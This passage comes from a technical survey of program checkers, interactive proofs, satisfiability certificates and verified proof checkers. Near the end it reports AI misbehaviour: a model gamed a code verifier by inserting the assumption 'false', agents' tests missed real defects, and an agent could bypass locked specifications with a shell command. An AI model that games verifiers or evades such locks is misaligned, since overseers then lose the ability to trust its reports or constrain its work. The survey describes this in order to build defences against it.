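|---|---|---|
| 1 | (6, 9), (5, 1) | 7 |
| 2 | (0, 5), (7, 9) | 2 |
| 3 | (5, 1), (9, 6) | 6 |

The formula gives $3 \times 7 - 3 \times 2 + 6 = 21$, which is 10 modulo 11. Even if the program is wrong on a ninth of the 14,641 matrices of this size, including $A$ itself, each trial is right with probability at least 2/3. A majority vote over about 250 trials reduces the chance of error to below one in a million.

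So the hard cases of the permanent can't be rare. With this corrector, an algorithm that worked on all but a small fraction of matrices would work on every matrix.

One wrong value spoils a trial, so the permitted error rate shrinks as matrices grow, from 1/63 for $n = 20$ to 1/303 for $n = 100$. A corrector can tolerate more errors if it collects more values than it needs. Two different polynomials of degree 20 agree on at most 20 points, so if one of them matches 61 out of 100 answers, no other can match as many. Decoding methods for error-correcting codes find that polynomial efficiently. Arora and Barak note that with refinements of this kind, the program needs to be right on only slightly more than half of all matrices.

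A program that is correct on less than half of its inputs may agree equally often with two different polynomials, and no procedure can tell which one its author meant. *Improved Low Degree Testing* (Arora and Sudan, 1997) gives a corrector for this case that produces a short list of programs, one of which is right on every input with high probability.

The method works for any polynomial of low degree over a finite field, not just the permanent. Lecture notes by Sudan, Redlich and Saraf present it in this general form and credit it to Donald Beaver and Joan Feigenbaum as well as Lipton. It also applies to machine-learning classifiers that compute such polynomials. The product $xy$ has degree 2, so interpolation can correct multiplication modulo a prime above 3 with three calls per trial, instead of the four needed by the method that splits both factors.

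### From a corrector to a checker

The corrector is useless unless the user knows that the program is right on most matrices. A second property of the permanent makes it possible to find out. *Expansion by minors* reduces a permanent to smaller ones:

$$\operatorname{perm}(A) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_{1i}\operatorname{perm}(A_i),$$

where the minor $A_i$ is $A$ without its first row and $i$th column.

The user can test one size at a time, starting from 1 × 1 matrices, whose permanent is their only entry. Once the program has passed the test for matrices of size $k-1$, the corrector is reliable for that size. The tester then draws random $k \times k$ matrices and compares the program's answers with the expansion, using corrected values for the minors. If they always match, the program is probably right on most $k \times k$ matrices, and the tester moves on to size $k+1$. At size $n$, the user compares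 the program's answer for $A$ with the corrected value. Unlike the linearity test, this procedure can't accept some other well-behaved function in place of the permanent, because each size is checked against the one below it, down to the 1 × 1 case.

The method needs many calls to the program, though. If each correction and each test is allowed a one-in-a-million chance of failing, a 10 × 10 matrix takes about 35 million calls, while the definition of its permanent has only 3.6 million products.

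Lund, Fortnow and colleagues (1992), in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*, found a much cheaper way to combine the two properties. Their verifier keeps a list of claims about permanents, starting with the claim that $\operatorname{perm}(A) = s$, and alternates between two steps:

1. **Expand.** When the list holds one claim, about an $r \times r$ matrix, ask for the permanents of its $r$ minors and check that they add up correctly. If the old claim was false and the sum is right, at least one of the new claims is false.
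2. **Shrink.** When the list holds several claims, take two of them, $\operatorname{perm}(C) = c$ and $\operatorname{perm}(D) = d$. Ask for enough values of $f(x) = \operatorname{perm}(C + x(D - C))$ to interpolate a polynomial $g$, and check that $g(0) = c$ and $g(1) = d$. Then pick a random $a$ modulo $p$ and replace both claims with the single claim $\operatorname{perm}(C + a(D-C)) = g(a)$.

Expanding alone would produce about $n!$ claims. Shrinking prevents this, and it rarely replaces a false claim with a true one. If $c$ or $d$ is wrong, $g$ differs from $f$, and two different polynomials of degree at most $r$ agree on at most $r$ of the $p$ possible values of $a$. The new claim is therefore false too, except with probability at most $r/p$. The verifier continues until only a 1 × 1 matrix is left, whose permanent is its single entry.

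For an $n \times n$ matrix of zeros and ones, the prime $p$ is larger than $n!$, so the permanent modulo $p$ is the permanent itself. The soundness error is below $n^3/p$. With a program as the prover, going from size $r$ to size $r-1$ takes $r^2$ calls. A 10 × 10 matrix therefore takes 384 calls, and the checker accepts a wrong answer with probability below 1 in 3,600. A 20 × 20 matrix takes 2,869 calls, and the error is below 1 in $10^{14}$.

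The protocol is also safe against programs that remember their queries. Such programs defeated the testers and correctors for modular arithmetic. Lund and colleagues' proof allows the prover to base each reply on everything it has received so far, as long as the verifier chooses $a$ after it has the values that define $g$.

### The sum-check protocol

This work began in December 1989, when Noam Nisan proved that two or more provers that can't communicate could convince a verifier how many assignments satisfy a formula. As Arora and Barak tell it, he emailed the result to several colleagues and left for a holiday in South America. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow and Howard Karloff then showed that one prover was enough, and added Nisan as an author. Until then, most theorists had thought interactive proofs could do little more than ordinary certificates.

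The *sum-check protocol* keeps the idea of replacing many claims with one claim at a random point, but needs no matrices. It verifies a claim of the form

$$K = \sum_{x_1 \in \{0,1\}} \cdots \sum_{x_n \in \{0,1\}} g(x_1, \dots, x_n) \pmod p,$$

where $g$ is a polynomial that the verifier can evaluate at any single point. The sum has $2^n$ terms, far too many for the verifier to add up.

1. The prover sends a polynomial $s_1(X)$, which should equal the sum over $x_2, \dots, x_n$ with $X$ in place of $x_1$. The verifier checks that $s_1(0) + s_1(1) = K$.
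2. The verifier picks a random $r_1$ modulo $p$ and sends it to the prover. The claim is now that the sum over the remaining variables, with $x_1 = r_1$, equals $s_1(r_1)$.
3. They do the same for $x_2$, $x_3$ and so on, fixing one variable in each round.
4. After $n$ rounds there is nothing left to sum. The verifier computes $g(r_1, \dots, r_n)$ and accepts if it equals $s_n(r_n)$.

To count the assignments that satisfy a logical formula, the two parties first turn the formula into a polynomial that has the same value whenever every variable is 0 or 1. "Not $x$" becomes $1-x$, "$x$ and $y$" becomes $xy$, and "$x$ or $y$" becomes $x + y - xy$.

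Three of the four assignments to $x$ and $y$ satisfy the formula "$x$ or $y$". Working modulo 101, an honest prover claims 3 and sends $s_1(X) = X + 1$, and the verifier confirms that $s_1(0) + s_1(1) = 1 + 2 = 3$. If the verifier then picks $r_1 = 40$, the next claim is that the sum over $y$ equals $s_1(40) = 41$. The prover sends $s_2(Y) = 40 - 39Y$, and the verifier confirms that $40 + 1 = 41$. The verifier then picks $r_2 = 7$ and finds that $s_2(7)$ and $g(40, 7) = 40 + 7 - 280$ both equal 70 modulo 101.

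A dishonest prover who claims the sum is 4 has to send a different polynomial, since $X+1$ would fail the first check. Suppose it sends $2X + 1$, which passes because $1 + 3 = 4$. At $r_1 = 40$ this gives 81, while the true sum is 41, so the prover must now justify the false value 81. It can send $40 + Y$, which passes because $40 + 41 = 81$. But at $r_2 = 7$ this gives 47, and the verifier computes 70 and rejects. Each false polynomial matches the true one only at 0, so the verifier accepts the false claim only if $r_1$ or $r_2$ is 0, which has probability just under 2/101.

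In general, let $d$ be the largest degree of $g$ in any variable. In each round, a false claim turns into a true one with probability at most $d/p$. The verifier therefore rejects a false claim with probability at least $(1 - d/p)^n$, so the soundness error is at most $nd/p$.

This depends on drawing the $r_i$ from all remainders. If the verifier chose only between 0 and 1, it would examine just one of the $2^n$ terms, and a prover who had falsified a single term would almost always escape detection. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at only a small fraction of points, so random points are very likely to expose even a single falsified term.

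The order of the messages is just as important. A prover who knew in advance that $r_1$ would be 40 could send $24X + 91$. Modulo 101, its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, and its value at 40 is 41, the true sum. From then on the prover could answer honestly, and the verifier would accept the false total.

The verifier must also evaluate $g$ itself at the end. Otherwise, as Wang (2025) notes in *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing Utilizing Low-degree Polynomials*, a prover could use a different polynomial throughout and pass every check, because the earlier rounds test only whether the messages are consistent with one another.

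For a formula with 100 variables and 400 three-variable clauses, the polynomial has degree at most 1,200. With a prime above $2^{100}$, the soundness error is below $10^{-24}$, and the verifier handles only 100 short polynomials. The prover's direct method, however, sums over all $2^{100}$ assignments. Wang regards this as the protocol's main practical limitation. Later protocols avoid it for ordinary computations by proving them one layer at a time.

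### IP = PSPACE

Adi Shamir soon extended the method to every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. No problem outside PSPACE has an interactive proof, because a computer can find the prover's best strategy against a given verifier by working through all possible conversations, which takes a lot of time but only polynomial memory. So the problems with interactive proofs are exactly those in PSPACE, a result written as IP = PSPACE.

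Shamir's protocol handles *quantified Boolean formulas*, which put "for every" or "there is" in front of each variable. Deciding whether they are true is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. The polynomial for such a formula has a sum for each "there is" and a product for each "for every", and the formula is true exactly when the result isn't zero. For example, $x + y - 2xy$ is 1 if $x$ and $y$ differ and 0 if they are equal. "For every $x$ there is a $y$ that differs from it" gives

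$$\prod_{x}\sum_{y}(x + y - 2xy) = 1 \times 1 = 1,$$

so it is true. "There is a $y$ that differs from every $x$" has the sum outside the product, which gives $0 + 0 = 0$, so it is false.

Unlike a sum, each product can double the degree in the remaining variables, so after 50 products the prover might have to send polynomials of degree $2^{50}$. Because $x^k = x$ when $x$ is 0 or 1, the protocol can keep the degree low by replacing a polynomial $q(x)$ with $x\,q(1) + (1-x)\,q(0)$, which has the same values at 0 and 1 but only degree 1. The verifier checks each replacement in an extra round of the same kind, and the total number of rounds grows as $n^2$.

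This protocol can serve as a checker only if a program for quantified formulas can play the prover. The prover's messages are numbers, and the program answers only "true" or "false". But a computer can work out any bit of any message with polynomial memory, so deciding whether a given bit is 1 is a PSPACE problem. The checker can therefore translate that question into a quantified formula and run the program on it. This means an honest prover needs only the power to decide quantified formulas. If the program answers "false" for the original formula, the checker can use the protocol to verify that the formula's negation is true.

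The permanent has a checker for the simpler reason that all the prover's replies are permanents. This argument fails for satisfiability because the sum-check prover has to count satisfying assignments, and a satisfiability program only reports whether any exist.

### Which problems have checkers

A program is more limited than the prover in an interactive proof, because the definition of a checker treats the program as a fixed function. In *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Babai, Fortnow and Lund call an interactive proof *function-restricted* if it needs to hold only against fixed functions and its honest prover answers only questions about the same problem. A problem has a checker exactly when both its yes answers and its no answers have such proofs.

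One direction is the construction used throughout, with the program as the prover. For the other direction, suppose a checker exists. To verify a yes answer, the verifier asks the prover for the answer on $x$ and runs the checker, sending all the checker's calls to the prover. If the right answer is no, a prover that replies "yes" is a program that is wrong on $x$, so the checker rejects it with high probability.

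Babai and colleagues show that if the program is restricted to a fixed function, even the hardest problems in EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, have checkers. These problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so a polynomial-time checker for them meets Blum's little-oh requirement without any unproved assumption. But the result no longer holds if the program can adapt its answers to earlier queries. A checker that worked for such programs would be an ordinary interactive proof, and every problem in EXP would then be in PSPACE, which most theorists doubt.

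Babai and colleagues also correct programs for problems that have no algebraic structure of their own. Any function on strings of $n$ bits has a unique extension to a polynomial of degree at most 1 in each variable. For example, $x + y - xy$ extends "or". For the hardest problems in PSPACE or EXP, computing this extension is no harder than solving the original problem, so a program for the original problem can be used to compute it, and Lipton's method can correct the result. However, the program must be reliable on the inputs that arise in computing the extension, and it may not be, even if it is right on most of the original inputs. It is unclear whether all these problems have self-testers and self-correctors in Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld's original sense.

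### Making the checker do less

Checkers built from these proofs run in polynomial time, which is a big improvement only for problems that take much longer to solve. For easier problems, *A (de)constructive approach to program checking* (Goldwasser, Gutfreund and colleagues, 2008) measures a checker by its *circuit depth*, the number of steps it takes when any number of operations can run at the same time.

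Composing checkers reduces their depth. The checker delegates part of its work to the program it is checking, and a second, shallower checker verifies that part. The program can do this work only if it can be translated into instances of the problem the program solves, so that problem must be hard enough. According to Gutfreund, Healy and colleagues (2007), in a report of the same title, it must be at least as hard as every problem in NC¹, the class that circuits of depth proportional to $\log n$ can solve.

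Given that, any problem that randomized circuits can solve in depth $(\log n)^i$ has a checker of depth $(\log n)^{i-1}$, up to constant factors. For inputs of a million bits, $\log n$ is about 20, so a problem that takes depth 400 would have a checker of depth about 20. The theorem covers graph connectivity, perfect matching and isomorphism of graphs with a bounded number of edges per vertex. Its proof uses nothing about these problems except how hard they are.

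For matrix multiplication, inversion, determinant and rank, Goldwasser and colleagues give checkers, testers and correctors whose depth doesn't grow with the size of the matrix. Earlier ones had nearly logarithmic depth, and all except those for multiplication relied on a library of programs for other matrix functions.

### A model checker that proves its answers

For many years, the proofs behind IP = PSPACE had little practical use because the prover had to do so much work. *iSMC* (Czerner, Esparza and Winslow, 2026) uses them in a working *model checker*, a program that decides whether a system such as a hardware design can ever violate a stated property. The checker can show a violation by giving an example, but its claim that none exists can be very hard to confirm. In the worst case, a written certificate for that claim is exponentially long unless NP = coNP, which most theorists consider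 unlikely.

iSMC stores sets of system states as *binary decision diagrams*, compact flow charts that test one variable at a time and end in true or false. It records each operation on these diagrams and each decision based on them. The prover then claims that the whole record is correct, and the verifier checks this in the manner of Shamir's protocol. It goes back through the operations, asks for values of the corresponding polynomials at random points modulo $2^{61}-1$, and uses extra rounds to keep the degrees low. The proof covers the record, so the user still has to trust that a record of that form answers the question they asked.

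Couillard and colleagues had earlier discovered that, with a suitable extension of the diagrams, the polynomials the prover needs are intermediate results that the solver computes anyway. The prover therefore avoids summing over every assignment.

Czerner and colleagues measured the overhead on the 53 problems from a 2025 hardware competition that iSMC finished within 15 minutes:

| Measurement | Result |
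|---|---|
| Solver compared with NuSMV, an established model checker without proofs | 5.84 times slower on average |
| Solving and proving compared with solving alone | 2.00 times as long on average |
| Verifier compared with prover | 33.4 times faster on average |
| Longest time for the verifier | 3.6 seconds |
| Largest soundness error | $2.54 \times 10^{-7}$ |

A proved answer therefore takes roughly ten times as long as an unproved one from NuSMV. Most of the slowdown comes from the solver, which lacks an important optimization because nobody yet knows how to prove that optimization's results efficiently. The verifier's time depends on the number of recorded operations, not on how long each one took. It is fastest relative to the prover when there are few operations on large diagrams, and on some problems with long records and small diagrams it takes almost as long as the prover.

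The prover also needs more memory, because the verifier works backwards from the final answer and the prover has to keep every diagram until the end. Czerner and colleagues also built a version that works forwards and lets the prover discard diagrams along the way. With their other improvements, this version used about a sixteenth of the memory of a system built from Couillard and colleagues' original components.

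But working forwards reveals the random points before the prover has committed to its polynomials, as in the example where a prover given $r_1 = 40$ in advance could get a false total accepted. The soundness proof for this version therefore assumes that the prover keeps no record of a query after answering it. This is reasonable if the user runs the prover on their own machine and worries only about bugs. A user who distrusts the server has to use the backward version and provide the memory it needs.

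## Satisfiability: when only one of the two answers is easy to check

The hardest problems in PSPACE and EXP have checkers, but nobody has found one for Boolean satisfiability, which is no harder than they are and probably much easier. The input is a logical formula whose variables can each be true or false. The formula is *satisfiable* if some assignment of values makes it true, and *unsatisfiable* if none does. Programs for this problem, known as SAT solvers, usually take the formula as a list of *clauses*. Each clause joins variables or their negations with "or", and an assignment has to make every clause true. Take these three clauses:

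1. $x$ or $y$
2. $x$ or not $y$
3. not $x$ or $y$

Only setting both variables to true satisfies the formula. Adding a fourth clause, "not $x$ or not $y$", rules out that assignment too, so the formula becomes unsatisfiable.

Engineers use SAT solvers to find out whether a circuit can reach a forbidden state or an attacker can get into a network. "Satisfiable" then means that the solver has found a way for this to happen. "Unsatisfiable" means that there is no way, which is reassuring but harder to check.

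### Using the program to find a solution

Suppose a program reports that the first three clauses are satisfiable, but gives no solution. The checker can use further calls to find one, much as the checker for graph isomorphism finds a renaming. It first sets $x$ to false. Clause 3 is then true, and the other two become "$y$" and "not $y$". A correct program answers "unsatisfiable", so the checker makes $x$ true. This leaves only clause 3, which requires $y$ to be true. The checker tries $y$ false, gets "unsatisfiable" again, and makes $y$ true. Finally, it puts both values into the original formula and confirms that every clause is true.

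Building the assignment takes one call to the program per variable. The checker accepts only if the final assignment satisfies the formula, so it never accepts a wrong answer of "satisfiable". If the assignment fails, at least one of the program's answers was wrong, and the checker rejects.

The same search can decide between two programs that disagree if the user knows that one of them, though not which, is right on every input. If the first program answers "satisfiable" and the second "unsatisfiable", the user uses the first program to search for a solution. If the search succeeds, the first program's answer was right. If it fails, the first program has made a mistake somewhere, so the second is the reliable one. *Identifying an Honest EXP^NP Oracle Among Many* (2015) calls such a procedure a *selector*, and constructs one for problems so hard that they can't have checkers unless the complexity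 classes EXP^NP and NEXP are equal. A user can't use a selector with only one program, or with two programs that may share a bug.

### Why "unsatisfiable" is harder

"Unsatisfiable" is a claim about every assignment, so no such search can confirm it. The sum-check protocol can prove it by showing that the number of solutions is zero, but nobody knows how to use a satisfiability program as the prover, because the program doesn't count solutions.

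*Is Satisfiability Checkable?* (2004), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, describes the open question of whether satisfiability has a checker. Since the search above checks the answer "satisfiable", a checker exists exactly when there is an interactive proof of unsatisfiability whose honest prover needs only correct answers to satisfiability questions. The other known proofs also seem to need a prover that can count solutions, or at least count them modulo some number. Nobody knows whether the prover would be strong enough even if it could solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, which would probably make it much more powerful than a satisfiability program.

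A checker for satisfiability would also give one for every other NP-complete problem, because any two of these problems translate into each other, so a program for one can also solve the other. Whether such a checker exists still appears to be an open question in late 2026.

### The limit on random self-reductions

Feigenbaum and Fortnow, in *On the Random-Self-Reducibility of Complete Sets*, showed that satisfiability almost certainly can't have a corrector like the one for the permanent, which computes the answer for one matrix from the answers for several random ones. Their result concerns *nonadaptive* random self-reductions, which choose all their queries before receiving any answers. The distribution of each query may depend on the input's length but on nothing else about the input. If any NP-complete problem had such a reduction, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its third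 level.

The proof turns the reduction into an interactive proof of unsatisfiability. Suppose the reduction decides whether a formula $F$ is satisfiable by asking about $k$ random formulas. The verifier receives some help in advance, namely the probability $p_i$ that the $i$th of these formulas is satisfiable, for inputs of this length. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the reduction's random choices $m = 9k^3$ times and send the prover all the resulting formulas.
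2. Have the prover label each formula as satisfiable or unsatisfiable, with a solution for every one it calls satisfiable.
3. Accept if the solutions are correct, the reduction concludes from the labels in every run that $F$ is unsatisfiable, and for each $i$ more than $p_i m - 6k^2$ of the $i$th formulas have the label "satisfiable".

The prover can't invent a solution, so it can lie only by calling a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. If $F$ is satisfiable, correct labels would almost always reveal this, and the prover has to lie at least once in every run. For $k = 10$ there are 9,000 runs, so at least 900 lies must concern the same one of the ten positions. The verifier allows a shortfall of only 600 there. The prover can succeed only if the number of satisfiable formulas in that position is more than 300 above its expected value, which has a probability of at most $e^{-20}$, or about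 two in a billion.

The honest prover in this proof needs only a satisfiability program, so the reduction would give a checker if the verifier did not need help in advance. But the reduction would also give every unsatisfiable formula a short proof that a verifier with that help could check, which would make the hierarchy collapse.

The result is conditional, because nobody has proved that the hierarchy doesn't collapse. It also doesn't cover reductions that choose their queries in many rounds, each based on earlier answers. Feigenbaum and Fortnow could extend the proof to a number of rounds proportional to $\log n$, but no further. A lie in an early round changes the later queries and may make more of them satisfiable, so the prover can tell more lies and still reach the required number of satisfiable queries. In their bound, the number of runs that the prover can spoil doubles with each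 round.

The result also does not exclude a checker that uses no random self-reduction. All the checkers then known for complete problems of natural classes relied on such reductions, so Feigenbaum and Fortnow concluded that a checker for an NP-complete problem would need radically different techniques.

In *On Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions for NP Problems*, Bogdanov and Trevisan (2005) extended the barrier to every nonadaptive self-corrector. The self-corrector's queries may depend on the input in any way, as long as it gets the right answer from every program with a low enough error rate. The error rate can be measured under any distribution that an efficient program can sample from. Cryptographers would like to show that breaking a code is as hard as solving an NP-complete problem. The result also implies that, unless the hierarchy collapses, they cannot use a nonadaptive reduction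 to show this for one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

Correction becomes possible if the program's errors are in random places. *Recovery Reductions in the Random Noise Model via Group Theory* (Nareddy and Mishra, 2025) gives a polynomial-time procedure that almost certainly recovers every correct answer from a table of satisfiability answers in which just under half of the entries, chosen at random, may be wrong. The procedure relies on symmetries such as the fact that renaming a formula's variables doesn't change whether it is satisfiable. Ordinary bugs don't cause errors in random places, though. A solver that mishandles some pattern in a formula may well do so under every renaming, just as a graph isomorphism program may be wrong about every labelling of a pair of graphs.

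Recent work hasn't removed the barrier. *The Gap Between Average-Case and Worst-Case Complexity* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) still cites both results to explain why the direct approach fails. The progress it describes comes largely from reductions that don't treat the solver as a black box, but a checker has only black-box access. The paper's own theorem shows that, for the whole polynomial hierarchy, whether problems that are easy on average are also easy in the worst case is equivalent to a question about how well fast programs can compress strings.

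### Asking the program for more than a verdict

In practice, users avoid this problem by requiring the solver to justify its answer. In *Certifying Algorithms* (2010), McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues define a *certifying algorithm* as one that returns a certificate, or *witness*, with every output. They require that a simple program can check the witness and that the user can easily understand why it proves the output correct.

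The first example is colouring the vertices of a graph with two colours so that every edge joins different colours. The witness is the colouring if the answer is yes, and a cycle with an odd number of edges if the answer is no. The colours would have to alternate around such a cycle, so the last vertex would have the same colour as the first, even though an edge joins them. The user doesn't need to know that every graph without a two-colouring contains such a cycle, because the program has already found one.

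Blum and Kannan's checkers use only the program's ordinary answers, but they need extra calls to the program and may reject a right answer because the program is wrong about some other input. A certifying program has to be written to produce a witness with its answer, but then one run is enough, and the program's mistakes on other inputs don't matter. A right answer can still be rejected if its witness is wrong.

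Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher adopted the idea after releasing an incorrect test for whether a graph can be drawn in the plane without crossing edges in their software library LEDA, according to *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (Abdulaziz, Mehlhorn and Nipkow, 2019). They then made nearly all of LEDA's algorithms certifying. By 2010, McConnell and colleagues knew of more than a hundred certifying algorithms, covering most of the problems in an introductory course. They also proved that any deterministic program with a formal correctness proof can be made certifying in a weak sense without a significant loss of speed, although their construction is artificial.

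The checker can have bugs too. A matching is a set of edges that share no endpoints, and LEDA's checker for maximum matchings is a program of fewer than 30 lines. It takes a matching and a labelling of the vertices that proves no larger matching exists. When Mehlhorn and others tried to prove the checker correct in 2011, the proof failed because the checker never tested whether the edges in the answer belonged to the graph. Adding two lines fixed this. Before that, when asked who checks the checker, Mehlhorn had replied that checkers are too simple to need checking.

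### A refutation in two steps

For "satisfiable", the witness is an assignment. For "unsatisfiable", it is a *refutation*, a list of new clauses that follow from the earlier ones and end in a contradiction. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, illustrates this with the three clauses above and the fourth, "not $x$ or not $y$". The refutation has two steps, and each one names the clauses it uses:

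| Step | New clause | Clauses used | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $x$ | 1, 2 | If $x$ were false, clause 1 would require $y$ to be true, and clause 2 would then be false. |
| 6 | the empty clause | 5, 3, 4 | Clause 5 requires $x$, clause 3 then requires $y$, and clause 4 is false. |

The empty clause has no part that could be true, so a formula that implies it is unsatisfiable. To check a step, the checker assumes that the new clause is false and goes through the named clauses in order. Each must leave only one possible value for some variable, except the last, which must be false. Steps in the older DRAT format don't name the clauses they use, so the checker has to search for them. The newer LRAT format names them, which removes the search and makes its checkers simple enough to verify formally.

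This witness takes two lines, but refutations can be exponentially longer than the formula. Czerner, Esparza and colleagues report that the largest ones at recent SAT solver competitions are approaching a terabyte. A user with a small computer might not be able to store such a proof, let alone check it.

*A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) gives a way for the user to check a refutation without reading it. The solver's side encodes the proof as three polynomials, one for the list of clauses and two for the numbers of the earlier clauses that each step combines. The verifier asks for their values at random points to test whether the polynomials have the right form and whether each clause follows from the two it cites. The verifier's running time grows in proportion to the length of the formula and only with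 the logarithm of the length of the proof.

The provers start from a refutation that a solver has already found, so they don't have to go through all the assignments as the sum-check prover for unsatisfiability does. In experiments with up to 250 variables, the verifier was several orders of magnitude faster than an ordinary proof checker, but the provers took about 150 times as long as the solver PicoSAT. One of the verifier's tests is sound only if a prover answers it without using its memory of earlier queries, or if there are two provers that can't communicate. A user can't confirm either condition, so Czerner, Krauss and colleagues recommend the method as a protection against bugs but not against a dishonest server.

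### Verified checkers written by AI agents

Software that proves other programs correct also relies on answers of "unsatisfiable". Verus, a verifier for programs written in Rust, generates formulas that describe how a program could violate its specification. It accepts the program if the solver Z3 finds all of them unsatisfiable. Z3 is an SMT solver, so it handles statements about integers and other data as well as true-or-false variables. It is a large program, and testers have found dozens of bugs that can make it give wrong answers.

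Such bugs matter more when AI agents write the code, since an agent rewarded for passing the verifier can benefit from any weakness in it. Philipp cites a model that learned to insert the assumption "false" into its programs. Anything follows from a false assumption, so the verifier accepted the programs.

Philipp's system, described in November 2026, accepts a solver's answer only with a certificate. AI agents, mostly Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all of its code and proofs, and no human reviewed them. A human decided what to build and reviewed the specifications. For most kinds of certificate, the agents worked in this order:

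1. They wrote a specification in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant in which a small kernel checks every step of a proof. After review, the system locked the specification against changes by the agents who had to meet it.
2. They proved in Isabelle that a simple reference checker accepts only valid claims, and Isabelle generated the checker's code.
3. Separate agents wrote a faster checker in Rust and verified it with Verus, against a line-by-line copy of the specification.

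The agents also modified z3 to write a certificate for each "unsatisfiable" answer. If z3 can't justify a step, it has to mark a hole in the certificate, and both checkers reject any proof that depends on a hole.

Verus relies on z3, the solver that the checkers are meant to test, so step 3 might seem circular. Philipp therefore had the checkers test every answer z3 gave while Verus was verifying the checkers' own code. The reference checkers provide independent support because they rely on Isabelle and need neither Verus nor z3. Another tool confirmed that the formulas sent to z3 matched the last intermediate form of the program inside Verus.

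All 3,726 of z3's answers passed. Both checkers accepted 3,710 of them, and a separate checker for fixed-width binary numbers accepted the other 16. Certifying the answers and validating the translation took about 22 minutes on a laptop, roughly as long as Verus had taken to verify the same code. However, 3,533 of the answers came from verifying the three fast checkers themselves, and the rest came from small examples, some of which an agent had written to explore Verus's features. The certificates therefore cover the code they were designed for, but the result may not carry over to other people's programs.

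The system also certifies answers from clingo, a solver for *answer-set programming*, in which the user describes a problem with logical rules and the solver searches for solutions. "No solution exists" and "no better solution exists" are the answers a user can't check by inspection. Both checkers accepted the proofs from 15,662 of the 15,693 runs that produced an answer and allowed proof output. The other 31 runs produced no valid proof.

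On proofs of up to 4.6 gigabytes, the agents' verified LRAT checker, written in Rust, was as fast as the best unverified one on a single processor core. With eight threads, it took 38% of the unverified checker's time.

### Errors in existing checkers and solvers

Comparing the new checkers with established tools exposed errors in three proof checkers and five solvers. One of the checkers, lrat-check, accepts a proof containing only the empty clause, with no references to other clauses. It therefore accepts that the formula with the clauses "$x$ or $y$" and "not $x$ or $y$" is unsatisfiable, although making $y$ true satisfies it. Another, drat-trim, reads numbers with a leading zero in base 8, so it treats variable 010 as variable 8 instead of variable 10 and wrongly finds a contradiction between "variable 8 is true" and "variable 010 is false".

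Four of the solvers, including z3 and clasp (the core of clingo), report some satisfiable problems as unsatisfiable. Clasp can also report a solution as optimal when a better one exists. None of these errors affected the answers that Philipp's system had certified.

The fifth solver, Sundance, gives valid proofs of the wrong statement. It ignores commands that withdraw an assumption, so if a user assumes $x = 1$, withdraws that assumption and then assumes $x = 2$, Sundance reports a contradiction. The agents' verified LRAT checker accepts the proof, because $x = 1$ and $x = 2$ do contradict each other. To catch the error, a checker has to read the original problem instead of the solver's version of it. Philipp's checkers for z3's certificates do this.

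Philipp reported most of the defects to the tools' maintainers on 18 November 2026. Within three days, the maintainers had fixed both defects in clasp and two of the three in z3.

### What the agents' own tests missed

The agents' tests passed on several pieces of work that turned out to be wrong. One was the formal description of Verus's intermediate language, which the system needs to validate the translation into formulas. It failed four of six reviews by separate agents, though the validation tool reported complete success every time. In the fourth review, the agent built a file in which two trusted components read the same symbol differently, and the system then certified a false claim. After the repair, the two components agreed on a million random inputs and a million altered ones.

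Another weakness was in the code that reads formulas about binary and floating-point numbers. A reviewer made 18 small, deliberate changes to this code, and the agents' tests missed 15 of them. Three of these would have made the system unsound, including one that swapped "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". The agents added 101 tests, which catch all 18.

A third problem was that the proof covered the checker's decision but not the code that printed it, so a version that printed "verified" for every proof it rejected still passed verification. The agents extended the proof to cover more of this code and locked the rest against changes.

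Philipp then planted defects. The verified checkers rejected all five false certificates, but the tools that controlled the agents' work had six gaps. For example, an agent couldn't change a locked specification with the usual editing tools, but it could with a simple shell command. The system also accepted tests that could never fail. Philipp closed the gaps, and the same attacks no longer work, though others may. The locks still run under the agents' own user account, so an agent that tried to disable them might succeed.

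The reviewers were separate agents, but nearly all of them used the same model. They may share blind spots as a result, much as two programs for the same function may share a bug. Philipp thinks this matters less for proofs than for specifications and reviews, because different kernels and solvers check the proofs.

### What remains trusted

Someone who uses an accepted answer no longer has to trust the solver, the certificate, or the agents' tests and reports. They still have to trust Isabelle's kernel, the compilers, the code that reads the input and prints the verdict, and the part of Verus that first translates a Rust program. That part has at least three known bugs that let Verus accept false claims. For answer-set programs, the proofs cover only the version produced after another program replaces general rules with specific cases.

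Above all, the user has to trust the specification. The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust. The specifications are about 2,500 lines, and a copy for Verus is about as long. Reviewing these 5,000 lines is much less work than reviewing all the code, but no program can confirm that the specifications state what the user meant. Even the published standard for SMT solvers contains mistakes. The reviews found a misplaced parenthesis in one definition and a rule for floating-point numbers that, read literally, gives different results from z3 on 12,867 inputs.

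A correct specification can also be incomplete. The LRAT specification requires only that the formula be unsatisfiable whenever the checker accepts a proof. A checker could meet this requirement while secretly rejecting certain valid proofs or sending a copy of every formula to an outsider, so Philipp's tools wouldn't necessarily detect either behavior.

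## Matrix multiplication and language-model inference on untrusted servers

In 1977, eleven years before Blum's report on program checking, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a matrix product using only the matrices themselves and some random numbers. The program that computed the product doesn't need to supply a certificate, whereas a SAT solver must supply one before anyone can check its answer of "unsatisfiable". Language models spend most of their computing time multiplying by large matrices, so a version of Freivalds's check also lets a user test whether a rented server ran the model the user paid for.

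### Freivalds' check

Suppose a program claims that $AB = C$, where all three are $n \times n$ matrices. The user draws a random vector $r$ and tests whether

$$A(Br) = Cr.$$

Computing $Br$ and then $A(Br)$ takes two matrix-vector products, and computing $Cr$ takes a third. If $C$ is correct, $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ are always equal, even if the program makes mistakes on other inputs.

Take

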